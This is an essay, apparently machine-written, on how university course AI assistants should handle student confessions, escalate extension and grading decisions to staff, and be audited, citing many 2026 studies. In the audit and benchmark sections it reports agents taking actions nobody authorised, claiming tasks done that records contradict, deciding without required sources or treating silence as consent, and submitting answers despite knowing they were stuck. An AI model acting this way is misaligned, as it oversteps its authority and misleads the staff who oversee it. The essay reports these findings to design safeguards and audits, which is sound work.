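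On balance, the assistant shouldn't report ordinary breaches of the integrity rules. Some students will keep marks they didn't earn, which is a real drawback. But without the assistant, staff probably wouldn't have heard these students confess either, so the university is little worse off than before. If somebody's safety is in danger, the assistant should involve a person at once.

An assistant that doesn't report students still can't promise them confidentiality, because staff may be able to read the chats. The University of Sydney's *You have a customised AI agent* shows instructors where to open an agent's conversation history. Sydney says the conversation patterns that educators analyse are anonymised, but a student may still be identifiable if nobody else in the class wrote about the same topic.

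It is hard to find a university policy that states plainly who may open these logs for a misconduct case. The University of Melbourne's *Cogniti for students* refers students to the platform's privacy notice. Student Discipline Defense's *Can AI tools save my data and put me at risk* suggests that disclosure may be more likely with tools inside a university's own learning management system. The firm sells its services to accused students, so it has a reason to worry them, but its point is plausible because the university may already hold the data.

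The model companies' rules about whose instructions take priority don't settle whether a course assistant should report a student who confesses to cheating. An instruction to encourage confessions and secretly forward them would seem to break Anthropic's ban on using Claude against its users. It is less clear whether a reporting rule that the university has announced would break it, so the university has to decide for itself whether to adopt one.

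Whatever policy the university chooses, it should tell students before they type anything what the software records, how long the university keeps it, who can read it, and whether an investigator can ask for it. Many students won't open a privacy notice, but most will see two sentences above the message box: "Your instructor can read these chats without your name. An integrity officer can see your name only if there is already a case about your work." A notice like this would also make a reporting rule more honest, though students would still have good reason to keep quiet.

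### Chat logs as evidence

If a marker later suspects the same essay because of an invented reference, the argument for opening the log is stronger, because the university is investigating a specific allegation rather than searching 400 students' conversations for one. Even so, an officer outside the course should approve the request, record the reason and open only the conversations about that essay. The student should get a copy of what the officer reads, since the OIA expects universities to share all relevant evidence.

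The panel needs the full conversation rather than the assistant's summary of it. Because a transcript existed, the OIA could tell that a university had wrongly treated "Google for synonyms" as an admission of using AI. A model could make the same mistake by summarising a long exchange as "student admits AI use", and nobody could check this if the university had kept only the summary. The panel also needs to see the assistant's questions, because "Yeah, I suppose" is poor evidence if the assistant had just asked whether ChatGPT wrote most of the essay.

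Logs can also clear a student. If she asked about sampling bias over three weeks and her paragraph improved each time, the log would be good evidence that she did the work. The OIA encourages universities to ask students for notes and drafts, so students should be able to download their own conversations for the same purpose. Deleting logs after a month may destroy this evidence before a case begins, but keeping them for years gives students a reason to be guarded. A sensible compromise would be to keep them until the deadline for challenging a decision about the assignment has passed.

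A log might show that the assistant caused the breach, for example by wrongly telling a student that the course allowed AI to rewrite her paragraphs. Many universities apply strict liability, meaning that a student can commit an offence without intending to, but intent usually affects the penalty. It would be unfair to punish her for reasonably believing the university's own software.

### Explaining the rules without judging guilt

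When a student confesses to the assistant, it should explain the rule, how to raise the matter with staff, and who can read the conversation. It shouldn't judge what the student did, whether by saying "Don't worry, everyone does it" or "You have committed academic misconduct."

The assistant can tell her that owning up early may help, since the OIA lists an early admission among the factors that can reduce a penalty. It can't promise leniency, because the student who admitted in the viva to using AI still got zero. That student spoke up only after examiners had raised concerns, so someone who comes forward before anyone suspects her has a stronger case for leniency. Before accepting any penalty, she should also find out whether the university will record the offence and count it against her later. An independent adviser can help her find out before she writes to anyone.

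For the student in the statistics course, the reply might read:

> I can't decide whether you broke the rules. The instructions for that essay prohibit using AI to write any part of it. If you want to raise this, you can write to Dr Shah, who can explain what happens next. Admitting something early may count in your favour, but I can't promise that. I suggest talking to an independent adviser at the students' union first. I won't report this conversation, but the university keeps it, and an integrity officer could read it if a case about that essay begins. I'll turn now to your question on problem set 5.

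If she hasn't submitted the essay yet, she can still rewrite it, or ask whether the rules allow her to keep the text and declare how she used AI. The assistant should explain this first, since it could prevent the breach. Whether or not she has submitted the essay, the assistant should not help her hide what she did, for example by rewording the text to get past a detector.

Then the assistant should handle her original request. If she wanted an extension that only Dr Shah can grant, the assistant should leave the confession out of the summary it sends unless she wants it included. Otherwise it would be reporting her in a message she thought was about a deadline.

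## When to escalate, and how to train it

A course assistant should handle a request itself only if it has the authority to decide it and is sure enough of the answer. Otherwise, it should pass the request to a person. The two conditions are separate, because software can be almost certain about something it has no right to decide. People tend to merge them because a new teaching assistant is usually both less certain and less trusted than the instructor.

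### Permission comes before confidence

In the statistics course, one student's answers earned 30 marks, but the recorded total is 28. An assistant can be almost certain of the sum, but a member of staff still has to approve the correction, however confident the assistant is. Authority over the mark depends on whom the university holds responsible for it. Dr Shah may change the mark even when her arithmetic is unreliable, and if she gets it wrong, the student knows whose decision to challenge.

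Security researchers apply the same principle to AI agents. The system in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) denies any request outside its fixed permissions, however confident the model is. Within those permissions, it asks a clarifying question when the model's confidence is low and prepares a draft when confidence is medium.

The course assistant may grant extensions of up to two days. If it is unsure which problem set a student means, it should ask before acting. It may not grant more than two days, even if it is certain that a bereaved student deserves ten.

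The assistant should treat what students tell it the same way. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent with permission to contact a partner organisation. A trusted directory that lists Alice as the contact helps the agent use that permission. Following an instruction in a retrieved document to copy in Bob would widen the permission, so somebody entitled to widen it has to agree. A student's "I meant problem set 4" is like the directory entry, but "Professor Lee already agreed to Friday" is more like the instruction to copy in Bob, so the assistant should look for Professor Lee's own record of the decision, even if students who write this are nearly always telling the truth.

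### The escalation threshold

When a decision is within the assistant's authority, the choice between acting and escalating comes down to cost. Let p be the probability that the assistant's decision is right, E the cost of an error and R the cost of a review by a person. If the assistant acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so acting costs (1 − p) × E on average. Escalating costs R every time, assuming that the reviewer gets it right. Acting is cheaper when

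(1 − p) × E < R

which rearranges to

p > 1 − R/E

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold, and the assistant should act only when p is above it.

Suppose a teaching assistant takes three minutes to review a short extension request. Fixing a mistake takes twelve minutes, because somebody has to restore the right deadline and cancel a late penalty. That is four times as long as a review, so the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. Ordinary code checks the request against the published rule, so p here is the chance that the model has read the student's message correctly. Acting without review leads to an average of 1.2 minutes of repair work when p is 90%, which is less than the three minutes a review takes, but 4.8 minutes when p is 60%.

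The numbers are very different for a mark at a pass boundary. Suppose a review takes ten minutes, and a wrong mark causes 500 minutes of trouble in appeals and an unnecessary resit. An error then wastes as much time as fifty reviews take, so the threshold for acting without review is 98% confidence. Even at 95%, acting would cause 25 minutes of trouble on average, compared with ten minutes for a review. A department needs this calculation only if it lets software award summative marks.

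The student is often the fastest reviewer. Confirming "problem set 4, Saturday at 5 p.m." takes her about ten seconds, while a mistake that wastes twelve minutes takes 72 times as long, so the confidence threshold for skipping confirmation is near 99%. Confirmation is therefore worthwhile even if the model rarely misreads anything.

Staff reviewers make mistakes too. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) accounts for reviewer error in a system where a small model can hand over to a larger one. If the reviewer is right with probability q, the threshold becomes q − R/E. With a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, the extension threshold falls from 75% to 65% and the pass-boundary threshold from 98% to 88%. Lowering the thresholds makes sense when the only aim is a correct answer. But when the decision belongs to Dr Shah, a low q is a reason to give her more time and better information,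 not to let the software decide.

### Whose costs count

The basic formula assumes that the person who spends time on reviews is also the one harmed by errors. In a course, staff do the reviews, but most of the errors harm students.

A department that counted only staff time could end up with an absurd policy. Suppose one student in ten complains about a wrong decision, and each complaint takes staff twelve minutes. A wrong decision then takes an average of 1.2 minutes of staff time, less than a three-minute review. The threshold for escalation falls below zero, so the assistant would never escalate anything. This calculation leaves out the losses of students who don't complain.

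Counting the student's side usually raises the threshold. If a mistake sets her back the equivalent of 48 minutes, on top of the staff's twelve, the total is 60 minutes, or twenty reviews, and the threshold is 95%. But escalation also makes her wait. If the wait is equivalent to six minutes, each review counts as nine minutes in total and the threshold drops to 85%. On the evening before a deadline, a wait may be far worse for her than that. We can only guess how many staff minutes a sleepless night is equivalent to, but leaving it out of the calculation would count it as zero.

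A wrong refusal can also waste more time than a wrong extension. A needless two-day extension might add six minutes of marking, while a wrong refusal might take up sixty minutes of student and staff time combined. If a review by a person takes three minutes, the assistant would need to be 50% sure that an extension is justified before granting it, and 95% sure that it isn't before refusing. The difference in time alone therefore gives some support to the rule that software may grant extensions but must leave refusals to a person.

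### What models do when nobody sets a threshold

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tests when models, by default, escalate a decision rather than act on it. Eight models predicted past human decisions or known outcomes, such as whether a lender approved a loan, a guest cancelled a hotel booking, or readers found a comment toxic. Each prompt included a sentence on how reliable a simple prediction was, for example that 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700 got their loans. After making its prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate.

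Every model escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but their thresholds for escalating varied widely. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a line to each model's choices to find its implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it escalated half the time. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, two models from the same company and generation. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was over 100%, so the fitted line implies they would escalate most cases even if they were certain to be right. Size didn't predict the threshold. If a university's vendor swapped one of these models for another, the assistant could escalate more or less often under the same instructions.

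The researchers then removed the sentence about accuracy and used how often each model escalated to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 201 of the 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Averages can hide large errors in individual conditions. GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate was 80% overall, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but in individual conditions it ranged from 38 points too low on loans to 27 points too high on toxic comments.

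The threshold works only if the assistant is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. An assistant that is overconfident by ten percentage points acts on extension requests when its real chance of being right is 65% instead of 75%. Acting then takes up 4.2 minutes on average, when a review would have taken three.

One seemingly easy fix is to tell a model how serious errors are. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that a wrong action was four times as bad as escalating, and counted how often each then made the better choice by that measure.

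| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Costs not stated, minimal or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen improved only when it was both told the costs and allowed to reason about them. When it could reason but wasn't told the costs, it predicted better but escalated less, so its choices were no better overall. These are small models by late-2026 standards, and larger ones may need less help. But a course can easily provide both by putting the costs in the standing instructions and leaving the model's reasoning on.

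Fine-tuning worked even better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that took the accuracy from the prompt, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio and compared the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model made the right choice in nearly every test, including those on film recommendations, which it hadn't trained on.

When the researchers removed the accuracy sentence, the trained model was right only about 84% of the time. It had learned the arithmetic but not how reliable it was, so it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from that. At very high cost ratios the made-up number rarely mattered, because escalating was right either way. At a ratio of four, where the threshold is 75%, the model was right between 48% and 68% of the time, which is about chance at the lower end.

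### The accuracy figure a course doesn't have

Staff would have to work out from past cases how often the assistant reads messages correctly, separately for each kind of request. The assistant can't determine from a student's message alone that it reads similar messages correctly 91% of the time.

Staff can check how reliable an assistant is on common requests. To be 95% confident that it is right at least 75% of the time, they need to see it handle 11 typical cases without a mistake. To be equally confident that it is right at least 98% of the time, they need to see 149. Staff on a course with 320 extension requests a term could check that many. But if the course gets five bereavement requests a year, the same check would take about thirty years, and the university will have replaced the model more than once by then.

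The formula also assumes that each decision has a right answer. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju could score a loan decision against what the lender did, but some exceptions have no agreed answer. If Dr Shah would give the bereaved student ten days and a colleague would give her five, no record can establish that the assistant has a 90% chance of being right. Staff then have no p to put into the formula, so they have to decide how much authority to give the assistant.

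### Selective grading

Selective grading, in which software marks only the answers it can score with high confidence, comes closest to providing the missing figure, because people have already marked thousands of short answers in courses.

Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026), in *CHiL(L)Grader*, tried this on answers from a university data mining course, several engineering courses and primary-school science. They trained a small open model on marked answers, then used a separate set to calibrate it by temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a single number. They chose the number so that, for example, marks given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. This doesn't change which mark the model prefers. On the data mining answers, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 27 percentage points to about 9.

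The software then accepted marks above a confidence threshold, sent the rest for correction, and was trained further on the corrections. Raikote and colleagues used the existing human marks as the corrections, so they didn't test how well a busy teacher would correct the marks.

Their headline result is that the system marked 35–65% of answers automatically at expert-level agreement. The measure of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa. It squares the gap between each pair of marks, so a two-mark disagreement counts four times as much as a one-mark disagreement. It then compares the total with what chance would produce if both markers kept their overall spread of marks but matched them to answers at random:

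kappa = 1 − (observed squared disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

If the squared gap averages 0.4 and chance would give 2.0, kappa is 1 − 0.4/2.0, or 0.8. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Raikote and colleagues treat 0.8 as comparable to agreement between human markers.

A kappa of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of the marks are right. The same errors produce a higher kappa in a class whose marks are more spread out, because the agreement expected by chance is lower. Kappa can also miss overly generous marking. In an earlier comparison by the same researchers, one fine-tuned model had a slightly higher kappa than its rival but gave 1.87 marks too many on average, so they rejected it.

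The detailed results are more modest than the headline. On the data mining answers, the system accepted 35%, only about 46 answers, at a kappa of 0.88. On engineering, it accepted 45% at a kappa of 0.84 with a strict threshold, and 90% at 0.67 with a looser one. On school science, where every test question was new to the model, kappa never rose above 0.76.

For the statistics course, this suggests using selective grading for questions that are repeated every year, and having people mark new ones first. Selective grading also suits practice quizzes better than exams. Suppose software marks ten short answers for each student and is wrong on 5% of them. If the errors are independent, about 40% of students will have at least one wrong mark (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

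### Asking a model how sure it is

A confidence score can be obtained from a model in several ways, and the evidence conflicts on which is best. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods on seven open models, which had to decide whether an answer met a rubric item. The first method was to ask the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 10, the second was to ask it the same question five times and count how often its answers matched, and the third was to use the probability it gave to the words "yes" and "no".

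Asking the models to state their confidence worked best. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 17 points with this method and about 23 with each of the two alternatives, even though one of them, asking the question five times, costs five times as much. Repetition failed because the models gave the same answer all five times in about 90% of cases, including many in which they were wrong.

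Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, ranked the methods differently. With one open model on school science answers, agreement across repeated samples had the smallest average gap, about 3 points, compared with 5 for self-reports. One likely reason is that Cong and colleagues recalibrated every score on marked answers before comparing them, while Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues used raw scores. A course with no marked answers should probably start by asking the model how confident it is, and one with a few hundred should test both methods.

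The best uncertainty score in the second study also took into account how consistently people had marked similar answers. Cong and colleagues grouped similar answers from the calibration data and checked whether the human marks within each group agreed. If they didn't, the software treated a new answer of that kind as uncertain. Setting aside the 40% of answers that this combined score rated least certain raised accuracy on the rest from 70% to 90%. For 400 answers, people would mark 160, and the software would mark about 24 of the other 240 incorrectly.

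Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues set a stricter target of at most 5% errors among the automatic marks, and their best runs could then automate only about 11% to 20% of answers. Confidence scores also cluster near the top, with 86% of the self-reported scores and word probabilities above 0.8. An instructor who sets the cut-off at 80% because it sounds cautious may therefore accept nearly all the automatic marks without review.

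A 5% error rate is an average across all accepted answers, and the ones just above the cut-off are wrong more often than that. The cost formula applies to each answer, so the cut-off has to depend on the accuracy of those borderline answers.

Newer models will mark more accurately than the ones in these studies, and that alone will let software mark more answers without escalating them, at the same error rate. Their confidence scores still need checking, because a more accurate model isn't necessarily better calibrated. In the first study, larger models were consistently more accurate, but their calibration improved only with some methods and on some sets of answers.

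### When handing over doesn't help

The threshold so far is based on the assumption that a person would get right any case the assistant would get wrong. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) argue that this is often false, and that predicting failure is a different task from predicting whether help will work.

The researchers tested it with AI agents doing simulated household tasks. They replayed each agent to the same point and tried three things: letting it continue, handing over to an expert, and giving up. Among the points where failure looked most likely, handing over was best in 46% of cases. Giving up was best in 48%, because by then nobody could complete the task. The failure score didn't distinguish between these two kinds of cases.

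Recalibrating the agent's confidence score cut its average error from 46 points to less than one, but decisions based on the score were no better. This is because this kind of recalibration changes the scores but keeps the cases in the same order, so any split made by a cut-off could already have been made with the old scores.

Training a controller on what happened after each choice worked much better than relying on predicted failure. On 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the helper, the controller trained this way handed over less often (35% of the time versus 48%), and more of the tasks succeeded (45% versus 37%). The advantage was much smaller on mathematics and question-answering tests, where the only available help was the same model checking its own work.

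Intervening can also make results worse. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that was very good at telling failing runs from successful ones. When it interrupted agents to correct them, one model's success rate on a question-answering test fell by about 26 points. If intervening rescues a share r of the cases that would have failed and spoils a share d of those that would have succeeded, it improves results only when the failure rate is above d/(r + d).

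The same calculation applies to checking marks. Suppose reviewers correct 60% of wrong marks but, on a bad day, change 5% of right marks to wrong ones. Review then makes the marks more accurate only if more than about 8% were wrong to begin with (0.05 ÷ 0.65). *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), on coding agents, similarly recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure.

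The main lesson for a course assistant is to choose whom to ask as well as when. It might be equally unsure about two extension requests, one because the student didn't name the problem set and the other because the syllabus and an announcement give different deadlines. The student can quickly clear up the first, and a teaching assistant would have to ask her anyway. For the second, Dr Shah has to decide which deadline applies and then tell all 400 students. If the deadline is in ten minutes and nobody will read the assistant's message until morning, the assistant should also tell the student to submit what she has.

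The objection shows that escalation may not make an answer more accurate, but a disputed essay should still go to an academic because the student is entitled to an academic's judgement. A more accurate prediction of what a second marker would give the essay wouldn't replace that judgement.

### Instructions, examples, training and permissions

The easiest way to make an assistant escalate is to write down when it should. Any instructor can do this, and can update the text the day the rule changes. But an assistant may look up a rule and still not follow it. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulated company whose policy required agents to offer a customer a 50% service credit before considering a refund. When the customer turned down an earlier offer and demanded a refund, agents in each of three set-ups looked up the policy in all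 30 trials but recorded the required offer in only 14 to 20.

Examples show the model how a rule applies to a real message. In the work by Raikote and colleagues, five marked answers in the prompt raised one model's kappa from 0.29 to 0.60, though adding more than five made it worse. Examples of escalation should include the reason, as in the exceptions study. "Pass to Dr Shah" alone could teach a model to escalate whenever a student mentions a funeral. Adding "because ten days is over the two-day limit" shows it which fact matters.

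Fine-tuning makes the behaviour less dependent on what is in the prompt. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (2026) trained one small model on many written procedures for debt-collection calls, then tested it on a family of procedures it had never seen. The trained model met 93–100% of the checks that came directly from those procedures, far more than before training. The study didn't test what happens when a procedure changes, so a university would do better to train the general habit of looking up who decides and to keep the current term's deadlines and limits in the course documents.

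Training also has to reward the model for detecting when information is missing. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed essential details from programming and database tasks or made them vague, and gave the models a tool for asking a person. Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer on the database tasks, solved 91% of them with complete information but only 39% when it had to request missing details. The GPT models rarely detected the gaps. Claude sometimes recognised that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

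The researchers then trained a smaller model by reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour instead of supplying example answers. The model gained 0.3 points for a question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for a useless or repeated one. At the end, it received a further reward based on the share of gaps it had found. It got better at finding gaps and asked fewer pointless questions, and training on database tasks also improved its behaviour on programming tasks. *PACT* (2026), on robots that assist people, builds the trade-off between errors and interruptions into training more directly. Its objective penalises the model for staying silent when a question would have prevented an error, and applies a smaller fixed penalty for each interruption. A course could use its own estimates of R and E for the two penalties.

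Permissions are the only one of these methods that holds regardless of what the model produces. But a permission can't make the assistant write to Dr Shah, or stop it from telling a student that she doesn't qualify. *PolicyGuide* (2026) points out that a check that runs before an action also can't enforce a step that comes after it. For example, a phone company's policy required the agent, after taking a payment, to confirm that the bill was now marked as paid. The course equivalent would be confirming that a new deadline has reached the website where students submit their work.

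These methods work best when each covers what the others can't. Permissions should limit the assistant's authority, and code should apply the fixed rules within those limits. When the code blocks a request, it should automatically open a case for staff, so that the student isn't left with an error message if the model fails to escalate. Training and examples can then teach the model the rest, which is mostly recognising what a student is asking for and who can answer.

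### A training set for one course

Few instructors will fine-tune a model themselves, but a university or vendor could do it with cases from many courses. Each case should contain the student's message, the time it arrived, the rule in force at that time and the relevant parts of the student's record, such as an approved disability adjustment. The label should specify who has authority over the matter, what the assistant should do and why, and it should be followed by a good reply. Staff can invent cases or rewrite old ones to avoid training the model on a real student's account of a death in the family.

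The most useful cases come in pairs that differ in one fact. In one pair, a student asks for a two-day extension either at 4:50 p.m., just before the deadline, or at 5:10, just after it. In another, a student says Professor Lee agreed to a Friday deadline, and only one version has Professor Lee's note in Canvas. In a third, a student asks for a four-day extension, and only one version includes the disability office's approval for flexible deadlines.

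Many of the cases should not end in escalation. An assistant that passed everything to Dr Shah would get full marks on a set made up only of hard cases, but she would soon stop reading what it sent. So the set needs plenty of valid requests for two-day extensions and ordinary questions about due dates. Some cases should look alarming without needing a decision from anyone. A student might be rude about a deadline the assistant can simply confirm, or mention last year's funeral while asking where to find the lecture notes. Other cases should require the assistant to ask the student one question before doing anything else.

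The set should also vary how students ask. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on tasks that included customer-service cases, and ran each task with several simulated users who behaved differently. A course could do the same by writing one request as a blunt line, a long apology and an angry complaint. All three should have the same label.

Their results also give a reason not to choose a model by its general reputation. GPT-6 Astra scored highest in mathematics, at 99%, but got 83% on the customer-service cases, where Gemini 3.8 got 94%.

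At least two staff members should label each case separately. If they disagree about what the assistant should do, the rule is probably unclear, and Dr Shah should settle it before anyone trains a model on one person's guess. Staff should also keep all the cases about a few rules out of training and use them to test whether the model can apply a rule without having trained on examples of it. If Dr Shah raises the automatic limit from two days to three, someone has to relabel every three-day request before the next round of training.

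## How to audit what the assistant decides, refuses and passes on

Suppose Dr Shah raises the limit for automatic extensions from two days to three, but nobody changes the setting in the extension tool. The assistant keeps sending three-day requests to staff, who approve them, so students get the right answer half a day late. Nobody complains, and Canvas looks normal. To find the mistake, someone has to compare what the assistant did with the rule in force at the time, and that requires a record of both.

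### What to record for each case

A good record lets someone who wasn't involved work out what happened and whether it was right. The record of the bereaved student's request might contain the following.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Ten more days on problem set 4; Wednesday, 10:40 p.m. |
| Rule applied | Late-work rule, version 3 |
| Action | Granted two days; sent the rest of the request to Dr Shah |
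| Reply to the student | New deadline Saturday, 5 p.m.; Dr Shah will answer by 5 p.m. on Thursday |
| Software | Model name and version; standing instructions, version 12 |
| Person who decided | Dr Shah, who approved all ten days |
| Time to a human answer | 11 hours 20 minutes |

Canvas would store only the new date, so an auditor couldn't tell from it whether the assistant had told the student something false.

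Auditors need to know which version of a rule the assistant used, because it can read an outdated document correctly and still give a wrong answer. *Carolina Guide* (Torkian and Zhou, 2026) describes a policy assistant at the University of South Carolina that gives each policy document a version number when staff publish it and keeps unpublished drafts out of the search. It also logs every step between question and answer. According to Farinas and colleagues, the MacEwan prototype for exam deferrals logs the passages it retrieved. This log helps an auditor tell a failed search from a misreading.

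The time to a human answer should be counted from when the student sends her message, because she is waiting even if no one has opened it. Her wait also depends on the order in which staff see requests. In the Michigan programming course, Phung and colleagues showed the instructor the oldest unresolved request first. That is fair for coding hints, but for extensions the request with the nearest deadline should usually come first.

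Keeping records for an audit puts students' privacy at risk. Students will have written about deaths, illnesses and debts just to ask for more time, and a fuller record does more damage if it leaks or the wrong person reads it. Removing names won't always hide who wrote a message.

A university can limit how many conversations auditors read by keeping two records of each request. The first holds the type of request, the rule, the action and the times, which is enough for most audit work. The second holds the conversation, and an auditor opens it only for cases in the sample, under the same kind of access rules as chat logs in an integrity case. The university can keep the counts after it deletes the conversations, but auditors can no longer make some checks, such as whether the model misread a message.

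### Agreeing on the right actions

Before release, the university should test the assistant on a fixed set of requests for which staff have already agreed on the right action. These requests can look like the training cases, but the developers must keep them out of training.

Raters can find it hard to agree on whether an answer is correct. In 90% of cases, the three people who rated the MacEwan prototype's answers all agreed on whether the documents supported the answer, but they all agreed on whether it was correct in only 56%.

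Sometimes the rule is at fault. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) examined the policies of a simulated airline and shop that researchers use to test AI agents, and found 17 places where the text allowed more than one reasonable action. For example, one airline clause bans changes to basic economy flights, while another lets every passenger change cabin. Agents disagreed about whether a passenger could upgrade first and then change the flight, but the test accepted only one answer.

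This distorted the scores. GPT-5 succeeded in 64.5% of attempts at the unaffected airline tasks and 32.1% at the affected ones, while two weaker models each scored only about five percentage points lower on the affected tasks. A university that chose a model by its total score would partly be choosing it for happening to interpret the policy as the test's writers did.

Cao checks each clause before looking at any results, asking whether it covers the situation, settles borderline cases, fits with the other clauses and relies on anything unstated. The statistics course's two-day rule has at least one gap, because it doesn't specify whether "the deadline" means the class's date or a later one that a student has through the disability office. Dr Shah should settle that in the rule itself. The airline test's maintainers instead edited individual cases, and two cases under the same clause ended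 up with opposite answers marked as correct.

Limits in the tools also help. The shop's policy had two ambiguities, but neither affected a task because the software rejected any second change to an order.

### Running each request more than once

A student usually asks only once, so the assistant needs to get her request right every time, and a single test run can't establish that it will. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*, a 2026 benchmark, tests agents on customer service for a fictional bank with 698 policy and product documents. GPT-5.5 completed 37.4% of the tasks on the first try, but only 20.6% on all four tries.

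Newer models do better. The best score on Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark*, an independently run version, was 51.3% in early December 2026. These results suggest caution about giving a course assistant a long procedure with many exceptions. They don't mean that it would mishandle half of its two-day extension requests, because the benchmark's tasks draw on an average of about nineteen documents each.

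Tests should also count steps the assistant left out. *PolicyGuide* treats a missing identity check or confirmation as a failure, just as it does a forbidden action. When software tracked the whole procedure and prompted a GPT-5.4 agent about its next step, the average share of tasks the agent completed in all four attempts rose from 42% to 62%. *Beyond IVR* (2026) uses 703 conversations to score how well customer-support agents follow multi-step policies.

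These benchmarks cover airlines, shops, banks and phone companies. No public benchmark seems to cover course rules, so a university has to write its own.

### Pairs of requests that differ in one respect

Training cases often come in pairs where one changed fact should change the action. Pairs where the action should stay the same are just as useful for an audit. Staff can write a bereavement request once, then vary only the student's name, her fluency in English, or whether this is her first message or her fourth. They can also have her claim an irrelevant status, such as class representative. If she claims an approved disability adjustment, the assistant should check the university's record, and only that record should change the result.

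The auditor should compare the messages the assistant sends to Dr Shah as well as the actions it takes. "Her grandmother has died" and "she claims her grandmother has died" could lead Dr Shah to different decisions, even if the assistant escalated both requests.

Models can answer the same message differently on different days, so one mismatched pair proves little. If the assistant escalated the request 18 times out of 20 under one name and 13 out of 20 under another, the difference could still be due to chance, but with 180 and 130 escalations out of 200, chance would almost certainly not explain it.

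In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) turned 40 invented healthcare scenarios into 400 cases by removing a fact, adding an outdated summary, contradicting a source or having a warning sign arrive late. The best of five small open models chose an acceptable action in 97% of the complete cases, but in only 78% of those with a contradiction. One of the researchers wrote the reference answers and no clinician checked them, so the percentages should be treated with caution. The method is still easy to adapt to courses. For example, a course could test what the assistant does when the syllabus gives a Tuesday deadline and an announcement gives Thursday.

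Zheng and colleagues also tested simple detectors that look for set phrases. The detectors caught every phrase their developers had thought of but none of the paraphrases. For example, a filter that looks for "died" and "funeral" would miss "we lost my nan on Sunday". Someone other than the filter's developer should therefore write the test messages.

### Four measures

An audit of a course assistant needs at least these four figures:

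- **Wrong decisions made alone:** the share of the assistant's own decisions that were wrong.
- **Missed escalations:** the share of cases needing a person that the assistant didn't pass on.
- **Needless escalations:** the share of the cases it passed on that didn't need a person.
- **False promises:** the share of replies that misreport what the assistant has done or what will happen next.

Wrong decisions include changes nobody asked for. Sierra found that many models did what the customer wanted but also took extra actions without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer wanted only a card replacement.

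*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) measures one kind of missed escalation in simulated compliance checks for credit. When some of the sources needed for a decision hadn't replied, the system should have escalated, but the basic version decided anyway in 55.1% of cases. Adding a layer that judged the result and tried to repair it reduced this to 6.5%. In a course, the missing source is often the instructor. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a safety test for agents, fails any agent that treats silence or a pending request as consent. An audit should likewise fail a course assistant that treats an unanswered request to Dr Shah as approval.

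To find false promises, an auditor has to compare the assistant's replies with the course records. "I've moved your deadline to Saturday" is false if Canvas still shows Thursday, and "I've passed this to Dr Shah" is false if no message exists. Microsoft's ThinkingBox applies the same idea to agents in general, grading them on the records they leave behind and ignoring what they report about their own work (Kundu, 2026, *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*).

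It is tempting to combine all this into one accuracy figure. Suppose two assistants each handle 1,000 requests, of which 100 need a person.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Routine requests handled correctly | 900 | 825 |
| Routine requests escalated needlessly | 0 | 75 |
| Hard requests escalated | 20 | 95 |
| Hard requests decided alone | 80 | 5 |
| Overall accuracy | 92% | 92% |

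Few instructors would think the two assistants equally good, because Assistant B's needless reviews take up about four hours of staff time, at three minutes each, while Assistant A makes 80 decisions it had no authority to make.

Accuracy can fall as an assistant gets safer. When Zheng and colleagues added rules that made their best model escalate more readily, the share of necessary escalations it missed fell from 32% to 24%, but its overall accuracy also fell, from 85% to 82%.

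Trinh and colleagues use a combined score that penalises both kinds of mistake. An agent that finds 80% of the gaps in its instructions by asking fifty questions, of which 8% are relevant, scores only 14.5%. But the score weights both kinds equally, even though a needless three-minute review is much less serious than a missed message about self-harm. Reporting the four measures separately is better because it lets Dr Shah decide which one to improve.

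### A bank's customer-triage agent

The most relevant precedent is a banking agent described in *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The agent, at the British bank NatWest, is for customers reporting fraud, scams or disputed payments. It asks questions, classifies the case and directs the customer to the right team. A second model checks whether the conversation should move out of the chat, for instance because the customer seems vulnerable, and if so offers another route, such as a direct phone line.

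In testing, the hand-over model's precision and recall were both above 90%. Recall is the share of conversations needing a hand-over that got one, so fewer than one in ten customers who needed a person didn't reach one. Precision is the share of hand-overs that were necessary, so fewer than one in ten hand-overs were needless.

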